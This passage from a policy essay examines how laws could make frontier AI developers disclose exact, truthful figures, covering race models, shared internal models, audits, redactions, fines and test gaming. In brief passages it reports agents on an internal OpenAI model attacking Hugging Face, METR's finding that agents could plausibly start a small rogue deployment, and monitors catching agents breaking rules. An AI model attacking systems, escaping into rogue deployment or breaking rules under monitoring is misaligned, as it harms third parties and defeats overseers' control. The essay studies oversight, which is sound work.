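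The alarm would be more useful if developers had already agreed on a pace, because a jump in spending could then be evidence that one of them had broken the agreement. Rivals have a commercial reason to accuse each other, but audited figures would let other people check the accusations. Total spending would still not reveal secret research on existing chips, and the post acknowledges that it offers no new ideas about how to respond to the alarm.

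### Access to rivals' internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency would go beyond publishing figures. Once a developer began using a model internally, researchers at rival companies would have to be given access too. This is meant to make automating AI research less profitable.

Suppose one company has the best model for writing code, and another has better data about scientific research. At present, the first can use its model to speed up its work on science and overtake the second. If both could use the coding model, the second could combine that model with its better data and win. A company would then have less reason to spend heavily on models that speed up AI research, since its rivals would get the same help. Rivals' safety teams could also look for faults in the model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an internal model, which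 outsiders could not test beforehand.

In the formula s = Δ/e, sharing models would reduce the lead (Δ), which is dangerous, but might also reduce enmity (e), because a company loses less from a rival's success if it can use what the rival builds. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and e is 1, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If sharing cuts the lead to 0.1 and leaves e unchanged, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If e also falls to 0.1, the chance falls to zero. Much depends on whether companies believe that a winner would keep sharing, and they have good reason to doubt it.

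The proposal's author expects disclosure to speed up AI progress in the short term by letting lagging companies back into the race. That could be harmful, because a slowdown is easier to arrange among fewer companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always makes a race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

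Enforcement would also be difficult. A developer might give its rivals a weakened version of its model or charge a prohibitive price for it, and the US government lacks the technical staff to check. Developers would still want good coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese companies could keep automating their research without sharing anything.

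### Publishing all AI research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay the development of superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate AI development together. Its "total research transparency" would make almost all code, algorithms and experiments public immediately, but keep model weights and customers' data secret.

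The AI Futures Project argues that mandatory disclosure would remove much of the incentive to race. Without it, a company might develop models that reason in a form people can't read, for fear that a rival would do so first. If the company could see that nobody else was trying, and knew that everyone would share any breakthrough, it would have much less to gain.

A METR employee who worked on its Frontier Risk Report supports the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For the report, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not ask open-ended ones, such as how they trained their models. The employee argues that if all research were public, outsiders could investigate anything that looked worrying. Competitors' researchers would be especially useful, on this view, because they have the expertise to spot a broken rule and a motive to report it.

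The same writer calls the plan "a very tall order". It would destroy most of the value of companies' trade secrets and give away much of America's lead over China, so a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. The AI Futures Project also has doubts. It estimates, very roughly, that two thirds of advances in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 14 per cent under the strictest secrecy it considered. It also worries that companies would avoid safety research that might make them look bad, since they could not hide the results.

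If a government required total research transparency without limiting the pace of development, it would narrow the leaders' advantage and could create the close race that Armstrong and colleagues fear. In theory, the plan avoids this by having the two governments set the pace. The main threat to the plan is a secret project, which could use everything the others published and reveal nothing.

### Capability and safety effort

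In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, "public information" means that teams know each other's capabilities, not how careful each team is. A law could require developers to publish figures on either, and the effects might be very different.

Among the bitter rivals described earlier, a leader with a lead of 0.1 has to cut its safety level to 0.1 because the next team might cut its own. If the next team were bound to keep its safety level at 0.7, the leader could choose almost 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 90 per cent to just over 20. Publishing the figure would not be enough, because a team free to change its mind could see the leader at almost 0.8, drop slightly below 0.7 and win. Figures for safety effort are most useful when the law sets a minimum, or when rivals would quickly learn of a cut and could respond.

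Published figures could also spread unsafe practices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which the best predictor of whether a player would act unsafely was what the opponent had just done. Players who were behind also took more risks. These results are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, but they suggest that a developer that learns a rival has cut its testing may do the same. Without a minimum standard, publishing safety effort could lead careful developers to reduce theirs just as easily as it could lead careless ones to increase theirs.

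The case for publishing figures on safety effort is stronger than the case for publishing exact capabilities. Developers can learn from capability figures how close the race is, and that knowledge may be what makes them reckless. Safety figures can help developers trust each other or help a regulator enforce a rule, and they reveal less about who is ahead.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness among AI developers, so the percentages follow from assumed values and are not forecasts. The models also treat safety as a single quantity that always slows development. But some safety work makes an AI system easier to sell, and a developer could be careful about biological weapons and careless about its own agents.

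In these models, only rivals see the disclosed figures. A real disclosure law would also inform regulators, investors and staff, who might make cutting corners less attractive by punishing it. The models also assume that capability figures are true, whereas a real developer might exaggerate its lead to discourage rivals, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles.

Disclosure could also speed up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this research advances at a fixed rate whatever firms publish, but they find that faster progress makes it easier for firms to agree to slow down. If developers published how their safeguards failed, and this helped researchers elsewhere fix the faults sooner, disclosure would encourage restraint through an effect that none of these calculations includes.

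## How could a rule be written so that its figures are exact and true?

Rivals, officials and customers can respond sensibly to a figure only if it is exact and true. Hospitals, employers and importers have published many figures that were neither, and their failures suggest what a rule for AI developers should specify.

### What the rule should specify

The rule should define the quantity and how to count it. American hospitals had to publish prices for operations, but many of their contracts contained no such prices, so they left those entries blank. Training compute is easier to define, but the total depends on whether it includes work such as generating synthetic data. The rule should therefore require developers to report the compute for each kind of work separately.

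The rule should also specify the date that the figure describes. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

A limit on the ratio between the top and bottom of any range would prevent developers from disclosing uselessly wide ranges, like a job advertised at $0 to $2 million. But such a limit works badly for rare events. If a model misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 test runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.9 per cent, and a developer could not honestly narrow that 15-fold range without far more runs. For rates, the rule should require developers to disclose the number of events and the number of runs, and let readers calculate the uncertainty.

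For test results, the rule should specify the version of the test, the tools and time the model gets, and the scoring method. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. In March 2025, METR asked the US government to lead in creating formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, including hacking and automated AI research.

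A fixed test stops measuring progress once models score close to the top. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way. A regulator should therefore be able to replace a test without new legislation, and developers should run both the old and new tests on the same model once, when the change is made. If that model scores 95 on the old test and 40 on the new one, readers will know that the next model's 50 on the new test is an improvement.

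A developer that leaves out a figure should have to choose among "not measured", "measured but withheld" and "does not apply", and give a reason. Otherwise readers can't tell why it is missing, as with the hospitals' "n/a". A developer that has not measured something should say when it will, because companies that could describe their minerals' origin as "undeterminable" had little reason to keep looking.

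### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The rule could also require a forecast before training and a comparison with the results afterwards. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests checking a developer's forecasts against each other. The length of a training run, its compute, the amount of data and the model's expected abilities should be roughly in proportion. If they are not, outsiders have a reason to ask questions.

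The length of the run and the size of the computing cluster, which Belfield would also have companies share, allow a simple check:

training compute = number of chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer forecasts that it will train a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer later reports 8 × 10^25 for a run of that length, it must have used the chips at only 21 per cent of their top speed or left some idle. Either is possible, but an auditor could ask for the logs to check.

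Developers shouldn't pay fines for wrong forecasts, because training often produces surprises and fines would lead them to forecast very little. A published record of forecasts and results is enough. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a developer would underestimate its models' hacking scores five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. Such a run would suggest that its forecasts are biased or that its methods need work.

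### A clause for training compute

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with "between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP". This may be true, but the top of the range is 100 times the bottom, and California's threshold of 10^26 lies inside it. At the chip prices and utilisation given earlier, the run could have cost anywhere from $12 million to $5.6 billion. The following clause would prohibit such a statement.

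A rule could require developers to publish each model's training compute in FLOP, counted by the method in the rule's schedule, as a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound could not exceed 1.5 times the lower bound. If the range included a threshold set by law, the developer would have to comply as if the model had passed it. A developer that could not meet the 1.5 limit would have to publish the narrowest range its records support, name the missing records, and give a date by which it will meet that limit.

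A range of 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 is narrow enough, but a developer that publishes it has to comply as if it had passed the threshold. The developer could avoid this by publishing 6.5 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25 instead, but if the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26, that range is false and the developer's own logs would prove it. A developer could still lie under this clause, but it could not avoid the law by publishing a vague figure.

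The clause will also catch some developers whose models are below the threshold. A start-up that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP but can only place the figure between 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 must either comply or keep better records. Belfield argues that reporting adds little burden because companies already hold this kind of information. He is probably right about large developers, but a small one that rents chips from several suppliers may have more trouble.

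Rivals would also learn roughly what each model cost to train. A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by requiring that the figure go to the regulator at once and to the public a year later. Finally, a strict limit may lead a developer that is unsure of its figure to invent a narrow range to satisfy the rule. Paragraph 4 gives such a developer an honest alternative. Developers might overuse that alternative, so the regulator should publish how often each one uses it.

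### Who would receive what

Tiered disclosure means giving a summary to the public and fuller detail to officials or vetted outsiders. Belfield takes the principle from the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. Under those commitments, companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

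*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the readers differently. Its scheme mainly covers reporting to governments, other developers and independent experts, rather than to the public.

| Information | Recipients under Kolt and colleagues' scheme | Recipients suggested by Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a coming training run | Government only | The public, if the benefit outweighs the commercial harm; otherwise government |
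| Dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Same as for compute, for the level the developer expects before training |
| Security measures | Government, participating developers and independent experts | A public statement that security is sufficient; details to government |

Belfield's answer on security seems better. Rivals have little need to know how another company controls access to its weights, and the details could be stolen from each extra recipient. Information about dangerous capabilities is more useful to rivals and experts, who may find the same fault in other models. Kolt and colleagues would let a developer describe a hazardous use of its model without revealing the model's architecture, data or compute.

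Under their scheme, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This reciprocity matters less when the law makes every developer report, but it could still encourage foreign companies to take part. Their scheme would also remove developers' names from some damaging reports before rivals and experts see them, though they admit that readers may guess the developer from the tests it ran. Readers would often guess correctly, because there are only five or six large developers.

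Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three reporting tiers for tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It warns of dangerous details and also of "attention hazards", meaning that a report may give people the idea of using AI for this purpose. A developer could leave the tasks unnamed and still publish the share that its model completed.

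The officials who receive the details need to be able to protect and understand them. Kolt and colleagues add that the officials need legal authority to act and independence from the companies. A single state agency may lack some of these. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely. Sharing would let a small state draw on New York's expertise, but it would also put more of the developers' secrets in one place. METR, which also holds such secrets, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

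Tiered disclosure can also become an excuse for telling the public nothing. The European rules allow this because they require a public summary only where necessary. The law should therefore set the minimum contents of the public summary, including the figures it must give.

### Secrecy as protection and as cover

Developers have secrets to protect. If a safety report explained exactly how an attacker got past a filter, other attackers could copy the method, and a rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its model. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A developer that discloses whether it trained a model against its chain of thought reveals something about its methods, yet readers need that fact to judge how much to trust the model's visible reasoning.

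Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a dispute in October 2026 over what outside evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, although Anthropic's chief executive, and then OpenAI, had recently endorsed evaluators' independence. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

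An outsider who reads the full version can check whether a company's redactions hide anything important. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the risk report, and METR published a synopsis of the redactions with its assessment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, after investigating the attack on Hugging Face, stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than OpenAI to hide the evidence.

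This check doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in the report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A rule should therefore require companies to list the unpublished evidence behind each conclusion and give a reason for each redaction.

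Redactions should also expire. A developer might reasonably hide the size of its next training run for a year, but it no longer has that reason once the model is old. The regulator could check a random sample of redactions against the original text and publish the share it found unjustified. If the regulator could also overturn those redactions, developers would have a reason to make fewer of them.

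### Checking the figures

Suppose a developer reports that training a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 1.3 × 10^26. An independent auditor could find the error by comparing the report with the cloud company's bills and the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Audits suit this kind of figure because somebody has already recorded it. An audit is less useful for a claim such as "the model cannot help build a weapon", because the records show only which tests the developer ran.

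Illinois will let the developer choose and pay its auditor, who may worry about losing the contract. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve the auditors. A legislature could go further by having the regulator assign auditors and collect their fees from the developer.

Requiring a senior officer to sign the figures gives that officer a reason to ask questions before publication, though a signature doesn't reveal errors. Signatures work best on precise statements. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR became more confident that its test results were not misleading.

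A signature does little to prevent mistakes that nobody in the company knows about. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and revised an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap before, so an honest executive would have signed the earlier rating. The rule should require developers to correct old figures, without punishing prompt, voluntary corrections. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers confirm or update their entries in a government register twice a year.

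Outside reviewers with access to the models can examine claims that an accountant cannot. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the most ambitious example so far. METR tested the internal models of four companies, read the models' reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. METR could then publish only the non-public evidence that the companies approved, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

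This access let METR set an upper limit on the danger as well as describe it. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. It said earlier projects had needed more caveats. But readers of the public report cannot tell what evidence the companies held back. Under a mandatory scheme, the private reports should also go to a regulator, so that someone other than the reviewer and the company can compare them with the public one.

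The terms of access can limit what a reviewer can find. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. However, the access excludes the model's architecture. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR had used information about architecture to conclude that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If METR cannot establish this another way, it loses an important reason to trust the monitoring.

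Other reviewers usually get less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside reviewers often have limited access and little time, and that the EU's code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. A rule could specify how many weeks reviewers get, access to a version without safeguards, and the right to return. The right to return would have helped after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps.

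Reviewers also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings in the Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that when drafting and redacting it they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because a company could no longer respond to a critical report by refusing the next review.

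The developer's own staff are most likely to catch a deliberate lie. The engineer who ran the training job already knows that 9 × 10^25 is wrong and needs only a safe way to report it. An exact figure helps her because she can show that it differs from the log. The late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed its whistleblower protections therefore also weakened enforcement of its disclosure rules. A stronger law would protect contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees, and would let auditors interview staff in private, as METR has proposed for its own reviews.

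### Fines, detection and reputation

Most duties in the state laws begin at $500 million in revenue, and California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent. A developer that cared only about money would publish a false figure if

gain from the false figure > chance of detection × (fine + other losses if caught)

The other losses include lost customers and damaged reputation. Suppose the developer would gain $20 million, perhaps by avoiding a delay to a new model. The table shows how large the other losses would have to be to deter the developer.

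| Chance of detection | Fine | Other losses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1 million | $199 million |
| 10 per cent | $3 million | $197 million |
| 10 per cent | $10 million | $190 million |
| 20 per cent | $1 million | $99 million |
| 50 per cent | $1 million | $39 million |

Raising the fine tenfold has much less effect than doubling the chance of detection. Random audits could raise that chance a lot. If a developer publishes 20 figures, 2 of them false, and an auditor thoroughly checks 5 chosen at random, the auditor has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one false figure. Checking 10 raises the chance to 76 per cent. If there is also a separate 20 per cent chance that an employee reports the lie, the overall chance of detection is 56 per cent with 5 checks and 81 per cent with 10.

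It is hard to predict how much a developer's reputation would suffer if it were caught lying about a figure. Investors don't seem to have minded how little OpenAI disclosed, but they might react more strongly to a proven lie. A business customer that had relied on the figure might cancel its contract or sue. But an honest bad figure can also damage a developer's reputation, and avoiding that damage is part of what the developer gains by lying.

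Legislators can impose larger losses directly. McKernon and colleagues propose setting fines as a percentage of turnover and requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that its developer has registered it. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day, so losing one day's sales would cost it 55 times California's maximum fine. However, a regulator might hesitate to cut off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and developers would know this. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith.

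### Tests that become targets, and tests that nobody runs

A measure that becomes a target often stops being a good measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a developer trained a model on material resembling an official safety test, much as carmakers designed cars for the driving cycle, the model would score better but might be no safer.

One remedy is to keep the test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from an existing safety test. AVERI did not want Google to see the questions in advance, and Google did not want AVERI to have the model's weights. Both therefore approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and then sent encrypted files to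 it. The hardware confirmed that it was running the approved code, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

The method would stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not from training on similar ones, and it wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test. Developers should therefore publish results from ordinary use alongside test scores, such as how often their monitors catch agents breaking rules in real work. The fuel meter in European cars also measures ordinary use, but these results would be a weaker check because developers run the monitors themselves.

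Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may also deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a hacking test will give an alarming result, which would cost it $50 million in delays and lost business. A reassuring result would bring in $5 million. The expected value of the test is

0.7 × $5 million − 0.3 × $50 million = −$11.5 million

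so a developer that cared only about money would not run it.

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. If a safe harbour halved the loss from an alarming result to $25 million, the expected value would still be −$4 million, so legal protection may not be enough by itself. It could also make it harder for victims to sue over dangers that a company knew about. A narrower version would stop people from using the report itself as evidence but leave the company liable for what it did.

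A more direct remedy is to require the test. Where a law can't specify one, it could treat an untested capability as dangerous and require the same safeguards that an alarming test result would. If those safeguards would cost the developer more than $11.5 million, the developer is better off running the test, even without a safe harbour. Small developers would find this expensive, so the rule should apply only to the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

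A developer required to test its model could still test it badly, for example by giving it poor tools and stopping after an hour. The developer should therefore have to publish how much time and computing power the tests used and which tools the model had. Belfield also proposes that developers name their outside testers before training begins and state how many weeks those testers will have. If a developer promised eight weeks and allowed one, readers would have a reason to doubt a reassuring score.
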